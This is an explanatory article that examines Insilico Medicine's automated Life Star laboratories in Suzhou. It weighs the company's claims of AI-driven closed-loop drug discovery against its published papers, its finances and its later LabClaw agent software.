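# Insilico Medicine's robotic laboratory in Suzhou

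## Planning, building and opening the laboratory, 2021 to 2022

Life Star 1 is an automated biology laboratory in Suzhou, a city in eastern China near Shanghai. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to look for new drugs, opened it on 29 December 2022. The laboratory is designed so that robots grow cells, treat them with chemicals, photograph them and measure their gene activity, and the results go back to the software that proposed the experiments. Most public information about the laboratory comes from Insilico or from people who do business with it.

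Alex Zhavoronkov founded Insilico in 2014. Its main product, Pharma.AI, is a suite of software for choosing drug targets, designing molecules and predicting the results of clinical trials. The company licenses the software but earns most of its money by selling rights to its own drug candidates and doing discovery work for larger firms. In its annual report for 2025, Insilico Medicine counts 28 molecules that it has brought to the point of formal safety testing and 10 programmes in clinical development. The furthest along, rentosertib, is for a lung-scarring disease and has finished a mid-stage trial in China. Insilico's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 30 December 2025. The offering raised HK$2.28 billion and was the city's largest in biotechnology that year, according to *Insilico Medicine Announces HK$2.28 Billion IPO* (2025), a notice from Cooley, the law firm that advised the underwriters.

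### The steps of early drug discovery

Most drugs work by attaching to one particular molecule in the body, usually a protein, and changing what it does. This molecule is called the target. Researchers choose a target they think drives a disease, then validate it by testing whether they are right. A common test is to lower the amount of the protein in diseased cells and see whether the cells start to behave more like healthy ones.

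Researchers next screen a large number of chemicals by exposing the target, or cells that contain it, to them. Any chemical with a measurable effect is called a hit. Hits tend to be weak, and many also attach to proteins other than the target. Chemists therefore make variants of a hit until they have a lead, a molecule that is stronger and more selective and lasts long enough in the body. Further rounds make the lead safer and easier to manufacture. Each round of improvement, from the hit onward, requires making new molecules. The company then picks one molecule, the preclinical candidate, for the safety studies that regulators want before any human trial. Insilico Medicine says it takes an average of 12 to 18 months to get from target discovery to preclinical candidate, compared with 4.5 years by traditional methods.

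Rentosertib went through all of this. PandaOmics, the part of Pharma.AI that ranks possible targets using biological data and published text, placed the enzyme TNIK first among five candidates for lung fibrosis. Other Insilico software then proposed molecules to block it. As part of the validation, Insilico's scientists lowered TNIK levels in lung cells, which changed gene activity in the same way as giving the cells the drug. The project began in October 2019, and the first Phase I trial, a safety test in healthy volunteers, started in New Zealand in February 2022, ten months before the Suzhou laboratory opened. Insilico's best-known success is therefore evidence that its software and chemists are effective, but it provides very little evidence about Life Star 1.

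Accounts of the laboratory often use the terms "closed loop" and "self-driving laboratory". In a closed loop, experimental results return to the AI and change what it proposes next. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, machines run them and the results guide the next choice.

### Why Insilico built it, and how long it took

Insilico announced the laboratory in June 2022 and wanted it mainly as a source of data. The company trains Pharma.AI largely on public material that competitors can also download: measurements of gene activity in patients' tissue, chemical structures, papers, grant applications and trial records. A company with its own laboratory can produce data that nobody else has. It can also choose which data to produce, which is arguably more valuable. In Insilico's plan, the software predicts how a cell's genes will respond to a treatment, the laboratory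 runs that treatment, and the difference between the prediction and the result is used to train the next version of the model.

Insilico Suzhou, the subsidiary that runs the laboratory, appears to date from 1 September 2021. That fits the chronology Margaretta Colangelo gives in *Drug Discovery’s New Universe*, an article from the week of the launch: about nine years to develop the AI, two years to plan the facility and over a year to build it. Insilico had existed for only nine years, so the first figure seems to include all of the company's work. Colangelo is an AI analyst who consults for Insilico, so she is well informed but not independent.

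Insilico raised about US$187 million in mid-2021 and another US$95 million in two steps, in May and July 2022. It says its investors' money has paid for the automated laboratory, among other things. The cost of the laboratory is less clear. In 2022 Insilico bought US$6.2 million of laboratory equipment from one Chinese manufacturer, about 7% of its purchases that year, and most of that equipment probably went to Suzhou.

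The laboratory occupies 1,665 square metres in BioBAY, a biotechnology park. This was more than a quarter of the space Insilico was renting worldwide in spring 2025. Colangelo reports that Insilico also intended to let other drug developers in the park use the facility, so that firms without a laboratory could run projects on its machines and AI.

### The six modules

Life Star 1 consists of six automated modules, with wheeled robots carrying material between them. Large pharmaceutical companies have owned machines of these kinds for years, though people have usually carried the material from one to the next.

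Tissue, blood or frozen cells enter the laboratory through sample management and quality control. A station of this type records each sample in the database and checks that it is fit for an experiment, for instance that the cells are alive or that the genetic material has not degraded. An error here affects all the later work, including what the AI learns from it.

Compound management does the equivalent job for chemicals. It takes in compounds made by others, stores them, and dispenses measured doses into plates, which are plastic trays with 96, 384 or more tiny wells. Insilico's equipment includes acoustic liquid handlers, which use pulses of sound to move droplets of a few billionths of a litre from one plate to another without touching the liquid.

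The cell culture module takes in living cells and nutrients and produces plates with a known number of healthy cells in each well. Incubators keep the cells warm while machines feed them and divide them as they multiply. This is one of the tasks where a robot most obviously helps, because cells grow at their own speed and need attention at night and on weekends.

The high-throughput screening module tests plates of compounds on plates of cells or purified protein. Its strength is that it can test many compounds, but it typically produces only one number per well, such as how much light the well gives off or how many cells survived.

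In high-content imaging, a microscope photographs treated cells and software measures many features of each cell, such as its size, its shape and the location of a stained protein inside it. The method suits questions where nobody knows in advance what a treatment will change.

The sequencing module reads genetic material from the cells as millions of short stretches of genetic code, which software converts into a measure of how active each gene was. PandaOmics already works with this kind of data, so the module's results can be fed back to the AI more directly than those of any other module.

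Robots called automated guided vehicles carry samples and plates between modules but run no experiments themselves. Colangelo describes several types, which steer by radar and are controlled entirely by the AI. Unlike a conveyor belt, a vehicle can take a different route for each experiment. Insilico says the modular layout allows it to add new methods later without rebuilding the laboratory.

### One target's path through the laboratory

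Suppose PandaOmics ranks a protein near the top of its list for a fibrotic disease. The design calls for Pharma.AI also to predict how gene activity should change if the protein stops working, and to draft an experiment to test that prediction. The sample module checks in cells from patients. Cell culture multiplies them and spreads them over plates. Liquid handlers add either a genetic tool that silences the protein's gene or a known chemical that blocks the protein, and leave other wells untreated for comparison. After a few days, a vehicle takes some plates to imaging to check whether the cells look less like scar tissue. Material from other plates goes to sequencing to check whether gene activity changed in the predicted direction.

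Both sets of results then return to PandaOmics. If they support the prediction, the target keeps its place in the ranking and the laboratory can move on to screening, where compound management supplies plates from its store and the screening module tests them for hits. If they don't, the target should fall in the ranking, and the failure becomes training data. Returning the results would make the process a closed loop. Without that step, Life Star 1 would be a well-equipped service for testing PandaOmics' predictions. The step was still only planned when the laboratory opened, and Insilico used the future tense in saying that the whole process will be automatic.

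One search Insilico had in mind was for synthetic lethality, in which a cancer cell that already lacks one gene dies if it loses a second, while healthy cells survive the loss. Another started from visible changes in cells, and a third from diseases of ageing, a long-standing interest of the company. According to Colangelo, Insilico originally planned to experiment with animal data alone. Good animal data turned out to be scarce, so the company decided to collect animal data first, find targets there, and then try to carry one or two of them over to humans.

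### The missing synthesis step

None of the six modules makes new molecules. The compound management module stores and dispenses existing chemicals, so chemists elsewhere have to make any new structure that Insilico's design software generates.

That chemist usually works for a contractor. Insilico uses more than 40 contract research and manufacturing firms. The preclinical contractors work to its designs and under its supervision, and compound synthesis is among the main services it buys from them. The largest supplier is WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that also holds a stake in Insilico. From 2022 to 2024, WuXi AppTec's testing, synthesis and manufacturing services cost Insilico US$48.9 million. Testing and synthesis by a second supplier, which Insilico does not name, cost another US$21.9 million.

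The combined bill from these two firms fell from US$29.6 million in 2022 to US$18.2 million in 2024. The new laboratory may have taken over some of their testing, but a simpler explanation is that Insilico's drugs were moving into clinical trials. The bill from its main clinical trial contractor rose from US$0.5 million to US$12.4 million over the same period. Either way, US$18.2 million is a lot to pay outside firms for testing and synthesis two years after opening an automated laboratory.

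The laboratory can in principle complete the loop between generative design and experiment for targets, because validating a target experimentally needs only genetic tools or off-the-shelf chemicals. It cannot do so for newly designed molecules. Insilico must order each molecule its software designs from a contractor, which makes it and ships it to Suzhou before a robot there can test it. The contractor may well test the molecule too, since Insilico buys testing and synthesis from the same firms, and in that case the molecule need never pass through Life Star 1.

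Synthesis seems to be the slow step. Medicilon, another contractor, has worked with Insilico since 2021 and has an interest in praising its client. It says each programme requires 60 to 200 molecules to be synthesised and tested over 12 to 18 months, or about 3 to 17 new molecules a month. At one dose each, all of a programme's molecules would fit on a single 384-well plate. A station built to screen chemicals in bulk does little to speed up a process that produces so few.

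Insilico groups its products in a way that fits this reading. It places Life Star on the biology side of Pharma.AI, next to PandaOmics, and keeps Chemistry42, the software that designs molecules, in a separate group. The launch publicity described the laboratory's role more broadly. Colangelo lists improving hits into leads and confirming preclinical candidates among its tasks. Life Star 1 could test whether a new variant of a compound works better than the old one, which is part of improving a hit, but the variant would have to be made elsewhere and delivered to the laboratory.

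### "Sixth generation" and the other launch claims

Insilico called Life Star a sixth-generation laboratory, which is the company's own label and not an industry standard. Colangelo describes the earlier stages without numbering them. Early automated laboratories incubated cells with compounds and picked the compounds that worked, and later ones also collected large amounts of data about genes and proteins from each sample. Life Star was meant to go beyond the fifth generation by having AI choose the target and design the experiment, which people had done in earlier laboratories.

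Accounts of the launch differ on how much the AI would decide. Zhavoronkov said that the "AI brain" would propose potential targets, design experiments and workflows, and "assist in the decision-making of target discovery and identification". In the same article, Colangelo wrote that a sixth-generation laboratory "does not require any human intervention", that the AI makes all the decisions about which target and which compound to pick, and that Insilico had completely removed human bias from the choice of targets.

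Zhavoronkov's version is much easier to believe than Colangelo's, which cannot be literally true of the compounds because people at other companies make the new ones. The only evidence about the daily running of the machines is indirect. In 2024 Insilico cut the hours of the laboratory's air purification from round the clock to 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on workdays. That schedule would be odd for a laboratory that needed no people, but it is weak evidence, because separate units kept cooling the key rooms and ventilation has little effect on a sealed incubator. Insilico later wrote only that it tries to minimise human intervention in the laboratory's decisions.

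Taking people out of the final choice of target removes one source of bias, such as a project leader's attachment to a favourite protein, but human preferences remain in the training data. PandaOmics learns partly from papers, grant applications and clinical trials, which reflect what scientists found interesting enough to study. Colangelo reports that Insilico trained its AI on several philosophies of target discovery, including those of researchers in Basel, Boston, San Francisco and Japan. New experiments would dilute these preferences only slowly.

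Insilico expected a new target from the laboratory within one year and hoped for several scientific papers within a couple of years. It also planned to shrink the design so that it could install copies elsewhere.

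## What the laboratory was used for, 2023 to 2025

Only one paper from the first three years appears to name the laboratory in its methods, fewer than Insilico had hoped for. It concerns TNIK, a drug target the company was already working on. In *AI-Driven Robotics Laboratory Identifies Pharmacological TNIK Inhibition as a Potent Senomorphic Agent*, Tang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested whether rentosertib, the company's drug candidate for lung fibrosis, also makes ageing cells less harmful. *Aging and Disease* published the study in February 2025, just over two years after the laboratory opened. Five of the paper's eight affiliations are Insilico companies, including the one in Suzhou. The others are two departments of a Suzhou hospital and the Buck Institute, an American centre for research on ageing.

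### Senescent cells and how to find them

A senescent cell has permanently stopped dividing but has not died. Cells enter this state after DNA damage or too many divisions. This is partly useful because a damaged cell that cannot divide cannot grow into a tumour. But senescent cells also cause harm by releasing a mixture of inflammatory signals, growth factors and tissue-degrading enzymes, which researchers call the senescence-associated secretory phenotype, or SASP. Senescent cells build up with age, and many researchers think their secretions help to drive idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, the disease rentosertib is meant to treat.

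Drugs called senolytics kill senescent cells, while senomorphics leave the cells alive and suppress their secretions. One senolytic, ABT-263, also harms healthy cells and can leave patients with low platelet and white blood cell counts. Tang and colleagues expected rentosertib to be a senomorphic.

The researchers used a common stain, SA-β-gal, to find senescent cells. These cells have unusually active lysosomes, the compartments where a cell digests its waste. The lysosomes contain a lot of the enzyme β-galactosidase, which turns a chemical in the stain blue. Overcrowded or stressed cells can turn blue too, so researchers usually also look for other signs, such as p16 and p21, two proteins that stop a cell from dividing. Bishop (2026), in *Liver senescence in focus*, describes these proteins as key effectors of senescence.

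### The experiments

Tang and colleagues used two methods to induce senescence in fibroblasts, the cells that produce connective tissue and overproduce it in fibrosis.

The quick method used doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug that damages DNA. The researchers put lung fibroblasts from the standard IMR-90 line in 96-well plates, exposed them to doxorubicin for two hours, and then treated them with rentosertib or a comparison drug for 72 hours. They repeated the test on a second lung line, MRC-5, and on skin fibroblasts from healthy donors.

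The slow method was to age IMR-90 cells by letting them divide repeatedly. Each time the cells filled their flask, some were moved to a fresh one, a step called a passage. By passage 18 the cells had stopped dividing. Some of the aged cells received a drug for 72 hours. In a longer, eight-week experiment, the cells received rentosertib continuously from just before passage 12 until the end.

The compound management, cell culture and high-throughput screening modules handled the drug treatments. The sequencing module measured gene activity in cells from several passages, and the imaging module photographed the stained plates. Tang and colleagues do not mention the sample-intake module in describing these experiments, perhaps because they bought their cells from commercial suppliers.

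The microscope took 25 pictures of each well, covering more than half of its floor. A dye marked the nucleus of every cell so that software could count the thousands of cells in each well and sort them into blue and not blue. The total and the number of blue cells can be used to tell the two types of drug apart. When the number of blue cells falls, the drug is probably killing them if the total also falls, and probably changing them if the total stays the same.

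The method worked when Tang and colleagues tested it with drugs whose effects they already knew. ABT-263 reduced the total number of cells, while rapamycin and torin 1, which are both senomorphics, reduced the number of blue cells without changing the total. The researchers call the analysis free of human bias. It does prevent a scientist's hopes from influencing the count, but someone still had to decide how blue a cell must be to count.

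### What rentosertib did to the cells

After doxorubicin treatment, rentosertib reduced the number and share of blue IMR-90 cells, and higher doses reduced them further. The reduction was about as large as with rapamycin, and the total number of IMR-90 cells did not change. The drug had a similar effect on the skin cells and MRC-5 cells, although the total number of MRC-5 cells fell slightly.

The groups were small, with three samples for each dose of rentosertib and six for the untreated cells. With three samples against six, the statistical test gives a significant result only if nearly every treated sample is lower than every untreated one, so the effect must have been consistent despite the small groups. A bigger problem is that it is unclear from the captions whether the three samples came from three separate experiments or three wells on the same plate. Agreement among three wells on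 one plate would mainly show that the liquid handling was accurate.

Rentosertib also lowered the activity of five genes for inflammatory or scar-promoting signals: IL6, IL8, IL1A, IL1B and TGFB1. Each group in this comparison had nine samples. The authors measured gene activity, and their methods include no test of how much of each protein the cells released, so their conclusion about secretions is an inference, though a reasonable one.

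Another difficulty is that rentosertib blocks other enzymes besides TNIK. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, found that 31 nanomolar of the drug halved TNIK's activity. Concentrations below 1,000 nanomolar halved the activity of several other enzymes involved in fibrosis, including a receptor for TGF-β, the signal that the TGFB1 gene encodes. Tang and colleagues used doses from 300 to 10,000 nanomolar, so blocking these other enzymes could have caused part of the effect.

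They dealt with this by silencing the TNIK gene with two short pieces of RNA, without using the drug. After doxorubicin, silencing TNIK had the same effect on the stain as rentosertib, which is good evidence that TNIK matters there. They also argue that the drug works by reducing TGF-β signalling, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from protein measurements in drug-treated cells, where rentosertib could have been acting on the TGF-β receptor directly.

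The results of the eight-week experiment were more mixed. Treated cells were less often blue than untreated cells at passages 16, 17 and 18, with four samples per group. At passage 15 each group had three samples, too few for the statistical test to reach significance however strong the effect. The activity of the inflammatory genes also rose less in treated cells. But the treated cells did not keep dividing for longer, and the activity of the genes for p16 and p21 did not change.

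That is roughly what a senomorphic should do, since it is meant to quieten senescent cells rather than revive them. It fits less well with the abstract, in which Tang and colleagues write that blocking TNIK "decreased cellular senescence". By the usual definition the cells were still senescent, because they had stopped dividing and the genes that keep them from dividing were as active as before. But fewer of them turned blue, and they made less messenger RNA from genes involved in inflammation.

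The sequencing data support the same conclusion, but only weakly. Rentosertib reduced the activity of groups of genes linked to inflammation, TGF-β signalling and low oxygen. The researchers then tested SenMayo, a published list of 125 genes that tend to be more active in senescent cells. Activity across the list rose clearly as untreated cells aged from passage 12 to passage 18, with a false discovery rate of about 0.013. Rentosertib lowered it again, but with a false discovery rate of about 0.155, meaning that roughly 15 in 100 results of that strength would be flukes. Some researchers accept rates up to 0.25 in this type of analysis when they are looking for leads, but the limit elsewhere in the same paper is 0.05.

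The comparison with metformin, a diabetes drug that some researchers hope will slow ageing, is unusable. Tang and colleagues list metformin among the drugs that significantly decreased senescence in worn-out cells, but two sentences later they write that it did not reduce the number of blue cells. In the discussion they conclude that rentosertib works better than metformin. The metformin results come from only three samples, and the dose, 3 micromolar, is very low for metformin in cultured cells. NDGA, a plant compound that they had included as a senomorphic, behaved like a senolytic and reduced the total number of cells.

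Tang and colleagues also suggest that patients might tolerate rentosertib better than rapamycin or the cancer drug regorafenib. One of their reasons is that rentosertib harms fibroblasts only at about 84 micromolar, whereas another research group found that regorafenib harmed them above 2 micromolar. The survival of one cell type in a dish is a poor guide to side effects in people. Tang and colleagues accept that nobody has yet shown in animals or patients that rentosertib works against ageing.

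### How much the AI decided

The title of Tang and colleagues' paper credits an AI-driven laboratory with identifying the drug's effect, but from the text, people appear to have made the important choices. Tang and colleagues write that they formed the hypothesis themselves, because TNIK plays a part in several processes regarded as hallmarks of ageing and rentosertib mildly inhibits other pathways involved in senescence. Software supplied part of the idea, since PandaOmics had helped to link TNIK to ageing in earlier work. The molecule already existed, the comparison drugs came from a supplier's catalogue, and the cell lines are used in many laboratories.

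Insilico had planned a closed loop that ran from samples to a PandaOmics prediction to a robotic test. The last step was to be "near real-time reinforcement learning", in which the AI model is rewarded when an experiment confirms its prediction and penalized when it does not.

The study followed only part of this general workflow. It began with a drug and a hypothesis rather than samples and a prediction, and it ended with data analysis and some follow-up experiments. Tang and colleagues report no updated model and no change in TNIK's ranking, and they do not describe using software to choose an experiment based on an earlier result. The closest the study came to a loop was feeding the sequencing data into PandaOmics, which used them for an ordinary statistical comparison between treated and untreated cells. Nothing in the paper indicates that PandaOmics learned from the data.

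The data have a similar gap. According to Tang and colleagues, Insilico built the facility to collect four types of information from each sample: its full genome, the chemical marks on its DNA, its gene activity and its visible characteristics. The company wanted to use these to train what it calls Life Models, AI models of ageing and disease. This study includes only gene activity and visible characteristics, though the laboratory may have produced the other two types for different projects.

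It is also hard to tell how much of the work the robots did. The paper describes the laboratory as fully automated and does not identify any step that a person carried out. Some of the methods, however, do not match any of the six modules. To measure fibronectin, a protein that builds up in scar tissue, the researchers used western blots, which involve separating proteins on a gel, transferring them to a membrane and treating the membrane with antibodies. People probably did this by hand. The protocols for cell culture, staining and gene-activity tests are much like those of any cell biology laboratory, so this work could have been manual or automated.

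Tang and colleagues give no figures for how long the machines ran unattended, how often they failed or how many hours of work they saved. The experiments were also too small to need a robot. The main doxorubicin test would probably fit on one 96-well plate, and a scientist with a pipette and a good microscope could finish it in about a week. The paper is decent evidence that Insilico can get usable biological results from the modules, but very weak evidence that an AI directs them.

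### Rentosertib's history and the 12-to-18-month figure

Rentosertib, the subject of the laboratory's main paper, was already in human trials when the laboratory opened, so the drug did not originate there. Insilico had chosen the molecule as a preclinical candidate by June 2021, and a second Phase I trial, in China, began in July 2022. Ren and colleagues, who describe the drug's discovery and its tests in mice, rats and 78 healthy people, list Insilico offices in Shanghai, Hong Kong, Abu Dhabi, New York and Montreal, but not Suzhou. The later mid-stage trial measured lung function in patients, which a cell laboratory cannot do.

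Insilico's accounts of how fast this went differ. Ren and colleagues give roughly 18 months from the discovery of the target to the choice of a preclinical candidate. The company's *Application Proof*, the draft prospectus for its Hong Kong listing, gives 18 months from target discovery to the first human trials. Ren and colleagues' version fits the dates. The project began in October 2019, which would put the choice of candidate at about April 2021, and the first Phase I trial began 28 months after the project started.

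Insilico now quotes a separate average of 12 to 18 months for reaching a preclinical candidate, which covers programmes from 2021 onward. Many of those programmes did not use the laboratory. The notes on fundraising in the draft prospectus imply that Insilico had chosen eight candidates by May 2022, seven months before the laboratory opened, and another 14 between July 2022 and February 2025. Some of the 14 will also have been chosen before the opening, and the programmes behind any chosen in 2023 had probably been under way for months when the robots started.

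The laboratory could still have made the later programmes faster, but a single average for the whole period cannot show this, and Insilico was already fast without the laboratory. The company would need to publish separate averages for programmes that used the laboratory and those that did not.

### Other papers and outside users

Insilico counts more than 50 academic papers by its scientists in 2025, 33 of them research papers. The Suzhou laboratory probably contributed to more than one of these, and it may well have produced data for papers that don't mention it, but it can't be credited with work that nobody attributes to it.

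A liver cancer study from late 2025 looks like the best example. According to *The Two-Front War Against Cancer and Aging*, Insilico Medicine's article about the study, PandaOmics analysed 1,047 liver tumour samples and 563 healthy liver samples to find genes that matter both to the cancer and to senescence. Scientists then silenced 23 of the most promising genes in cells. Silencing most of them slowed the cancer cells, but only silencing PRPF19 or MAPK9 also lowered the activity of senescence genes and spared normal cells.

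This is almost exactly the job Insilico designed Life Star 1 to do. The liver study would also make a better test of a closed loop than the rentosertib study, because 21 of the 23 genes fell short in some way and Insilico could have retrained PandaOmics on those results. However, Insilico does not mention the robotic laboratory or any such retraining in the article. The experiments may have taken place in Suzhou, at another Insilico site or at a contractor.

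Insilico had planned to let other firms in the BioBAY park use the laboratory, but there seems to be no public record of any company or university doing so between 2023 and 2025. The closest thing to outside use is the listing of two hospital departments, dermatology and geriatrics, on the rentosertib paper. Tang and colleagues do not explain what the departments contributed, and the cells did not come from the hospital's patients. Insilico may also have used the laboratory for some of its discovery work for larger drug companies without either side announcing it.

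## A humanoid robot, a second laboratory and AI agents, 2025 to 2026

By early 2025 Zhavoronkov was saying openly that automated laboratories still needed people. Insilico responded by unveiling Supervisor, a two-legged humanoid robot, on 5 March 2025. According to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico Medicine raises $110M for new trials and robotic helping hands*, the robot was a first prototype.

### The Supervisor robot

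Zhavoronkov's reason for building the robot was that even automated equipment needs someone to change the reagents and do the maintenance. A liquid handler can fill plates unattended, but it stops when a bottle is empty, and whoever refills it has to open doors, unscrew caps and press buttons made for human hands. In the release for the robot, he said this made it "virtually impossible to have human-free fully-autonomous robotics facilities".

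That was 26 months after Insilico opened a laboratory that, according to Colangelo, needed no human intervention at all. The two statements are partly compatible, because the launch publicity was mostly about who makes the scientific decisions, and a laboratory where AI picks every target could still need a technician to refill the bottles. But Colangelo made no exception for such work. Zhavoronkov had a reason to stress the problem, since he was promoting a new robot, but he had also had two years to see what the machines in Suzhou needed.

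Supervisor's first duties were to collect training data, give tours, supervise the laboratory and provide telepresence, which lets a scientist elsewhere look around through the robot's cameras. None of these jobs requires the robot to touch a sample. Insilico wanted it to learn pipetting, working with reagents and operating equipment later, and the training data were presumably for this. Humanoid robots usually learn such skills from recordings of a person steering the robot through a task many times. Developers then train a model to reproduce the movements from camera images. A robot trained this way can do well in ordinary cases and still fail when a tube sits at an odd angle, and in cell culture a single wrong touch can contaminate a week's work.

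There is a decent case for a humanoid, because a robot with good hands could in principle use the instruments Insilico already owns, and redesigning them all would be expensive. The case is weak for pipetting, which the laboratory's liquid handlers already do faster and more accurately than a hand could. The robot would be most useful for refilling and maintenance, the jobs Zhavoronkov named, though maintenance is probably the hardest to teach. Legs add little, since the floor is level and wheeled vehicles already get around on it.

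It is unclear whether Supervisor has learned any of this. In December 2025 BioWorld published a photograph of Zhavoronkov with a humanoid that, according to the caption, "runs all preclinical tests in the Hong Kong lab". This is very unlikely, because preclinical tests include safety studies in animals, Insilico buys much of its preclinical work from contractors, and the robot was still a prototype nine months earlier. The caption may still be right about the location, in which case the robot, or another like it, was in Hong Kong by then, not Suzhou.

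Insilico does not mention the robot in the business review in its *Interim Report 2026* or in the prepared remarks in its *2026 Insilico Interim Earnings Call Transcript*, from August. There seems to be no published account of an experiment that Supervisor carried out.

### What Life Star 2 is

Insilico has published little about Life Star 2. The name was in use by the company's share listing in December 2025. According to RTTNews' *Insilico Medicine Debuts on HKEX as First AI-Driven Biotech under Chapter 8.05*, the company was expanding its automation through its "Life Star 1 and Life Star 2 facilities", which sounds like two working laboratories. Insilico's own release for the listing describes an upgrade, which could equally mean new equipment in the existing rooms in Suzhou.

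A third possibility is that Life Star 2 is partly software. The product chart in Insilico Medicine's *Annual Report 2025* shows it next to PandaOmics and labels it "Automated Lab Operating Environment". Life Star 1 is not on the chart, perhaps because Life Star 2 has replaced it or because Insilico prefers to advertise the newer name. The company's spending plan for the listing refers to "our automated lab", in the singular.

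In the business reviews in its annual and interim reports, Insilico gives no address, opening date, floor area or equipment list for Life Star 2. Nor does it say whether Life Star 2 replaces Life Star 1 or works alongside it. Suzhou is a reasonable guess for the location, but Insilico also does discovery work elsewhere. In April 2026, it nominated its first preclinical candidate discovered and developed in the United Arab Emirates. Insilico reports that its lease liabilities rose from US$2.6 million to US$6.0 million in 2025 because it renewed and expanded a lease. The expansion could be for a new laboratory or more office space.

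The evidence best fits a new generation of equipment and control software, which may or may not have its own building. By the end of 2025 Insilico had spent none of the money raised in its listing, so it must have paid for whatever existed by then with older funds.

### The money for the laboratory

The listing raised HK$2,350.3 million after costs, including proceeds from extra shares issued in January 2026. Insilico set aside 12% of this, HK$282.04 million or about US$36 million, to develop and expand the automated laboratory. That is nearly six times what it paid its main Chinese equipment supplier in 2022, the year it opened Life Star 1.

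The first figures on how Insilico is spending the money come from Insilico Medicine's interim report and run to 30 June 2026:

| Purpose | Set aside (HK$ million) | Spent (HK$ million) | Share spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials of the main drug candidates | 1,128.14 | 43.83 | 4% |
| Early-stage discovery and other candidates | 470.06 | 115.46 | 25% |
| New AI models and experiments to validate them | 352.55 | 60.69 | 17% |
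| Automated laboratory | 282.04 | 12.77 | 5% |
| Working capital and general purposes | 117.52 | 22.35 | 19% |

The HK$12.77 million spent on the laboratory is about US$1.6 million. Clinical trials are the only budget item of which Insilico has spent a smaller share, and more than two-fifths of the trial budget is for American trials of rentosertib, on which it has spent nothing so far. The company expects to use the rest of the laboratory money within three to four years, but at the pace of the first half of 2026 this would take more than ten years.

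Laboratories tend to buy expensive machines in batches, so a slow start means little by itself. But Insilico also states that at the end of June it had no detailed plans for material investments or capital assets. This suggests that the company had not yet settled the design of a big expansion, although listed companies often include such a statement as a formality, and Insilico may not consider the laboratory large enough to count as material.

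Insilico Medicine's accounts do not list the laboratory's revenue separately. They divide the company's 2025 revenue into drug discovery, pipeline development, software and other discovery. In the first half of 2026, drug discovery and pipeline development made up 97% of total revenue of US$106.3 million. Some of that may pay for experiments run by the robots, since drug companies hire Insilico for whole projects. Insilico once hoped to earn fees from outside users in the BioBAY park, and any such fees would also be included in one of the broader categories.

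The accounts show no obvious saving on contractors either. Outside firms received US$47.1 million of the US$81.4 million Insilico spent on research and development in 2025, and US$24.4 million of the US$49.3 million it spent in the first half of 2026. Excluding share-based pay, contractors accounted for about 60% of the spending in both periods. Much of this money pays for clinical trials, so the figures do not mean that the laboratory is idle. In the first half of 2026, Insilico paid contractors about 15 times as much as it spent on the laboratory from the money raised in its listing.

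### How LabClaw works

In May 2026 Insilico announced LabClaw, software in which AI agents plan and coordinate experiments in Life Star 2. An AI agent is usually a language model that can call other programs and act on what they return. Insilico released several agents in the first half of 2026, including PandaClaw, which it says has nine skills for analysing biological data. Because LabClaw directs machines that produce new data, its mistakes use up cells, chemicals and days of work, whereas a scientist can simply rerun a bad PandaClaw analysis of existing data.

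LabClaw consists of five agents with different roles, 28 skill modules, 20 workflow steps and eight templates. The skill modules are presumably similar to what Insilico calls "skills" elsewhere in its software, which are validated procedures packaged for agents to reuse. The workflow steps appear to be actions that the agents combine into an experiment, such as spreading cells on a plate or adding a compound. The templates would then be ready-made sequences of steps for common experiments.

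Backend software checks the agents' work, and a person must approve it, because language models can write a plausible protocol that cannot work. A protocol might put more liquid into a well than the well can hold, or send two plates to the same incubator slot. Building every experiment from a fixed set of 20 steps makes such errors less likely, but it also limits the experiments the agents can design. An experiment that needs a step outside the set probably has to wait until an engineer adds it.

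### The anti-ageing case

Insilico illustrates LabClaw with a search for anti-ageing drug targets. The example begins with 20 proposed targets and a seven-step procedure for testing them. Software analyses the data automatically, and LabClaw re-ranks the targets according to the results. A person has to confirm the work at three points.

Three confirmations take little work in an experiment that probably lasts days or weeks, and they let a scientist stop a bad plan before it wastes material. What the scientist does at each confirmation matters more. The confirmations offer little protection if the scientist approves everything, but a scientist who reads the plan closely and rewrites half of it is still designing the experiment. Insilico gives no error rates, so it is unclear how often people had to correct the agents.

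It gives no throughput figure either. Testing twenty targets in three wells each would take 60 wells, which would fit on one 96-well plate with room for untreated cells. If the experiment was about that size, a scientist could do it by hand, as with the rentosertib experiments. The case for LabClaw would then depend on running many such experiments at once or saving people's time, and Insilico has published no numbers on either.

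The most important omission is a validated target. Re-ranking always produces a new order, even when the results are mostly noise. To show that the new order is better, Insilico would have to further test some targets from both the top and the bottom of the list and see whether those from the top do better.

Validating a target can take a long time, as it did in Insilico's pain programme. PandaOmics and other models used patient data to identify an undisclosed target, which the company calls Target Z. Feng Ren, Insilico's co-chief executive, said on the August call recorded by Insilico Medicine that validating it took eight months. The scientists developed mice without the target, which were less sensitive to pain, and tested an early compound in several animal models. None of the six modules in Suzhou can do animal studies. A cell experiment could help narrow a list of 20 anti-ageing targets,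 but the remaining targets would still need much more validation. Ren credited PandaOmics and the molecule-design software with the pain programme and did not mention the automated laboratory.

Neither Insilico nor anyone outside the company seems to have published further results from LabClaw by early December 2026. Insilico's interim report covers the month LabClaw was announced, but the company left it out of the section on its new AI agents. In the prepared remarks for the August call, Zhavoronkov spoke at length about AI strategy without mentioning LabClaw or the laboratory.

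In the questions afterwards, an Insilico executive told an analyst that experimental validation was the company's "ultimate moat", meaning the advantage that rivals would find hardest to copy. The executive added that the big AI companies would struggle to catch up without a presence in China and the contract laboratories there, which can validate results very rapidly. The executive didn't mention the robots, although this would have been an obvious moment to do so if they were already Insilico's fastest way to test its predictions.

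The same executive said that drug discovery still needs a human in the loop "to some extent", because medicinal chemists will not make a molecule that does not look like a drug to them. The AI therefore has to adjust to their habits.

### What LabClaw implies about the loop promised in 2022

When it announced LabClaw, Insilico said that earlier automated laboratories had rigid workflows, relied on people to coordinate the work between stations, and did not feed data back.

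Insilico had promised in 2022 that Life Star 1 would avoid all of these problems. The wheeled robots were meant to solve the first two. Zhavoronkov also said at the launch, in a statement that Colangelo reproduces, that the AI brain would design experiments and workflows "based on experimental results", which it can only do if it receives those results.

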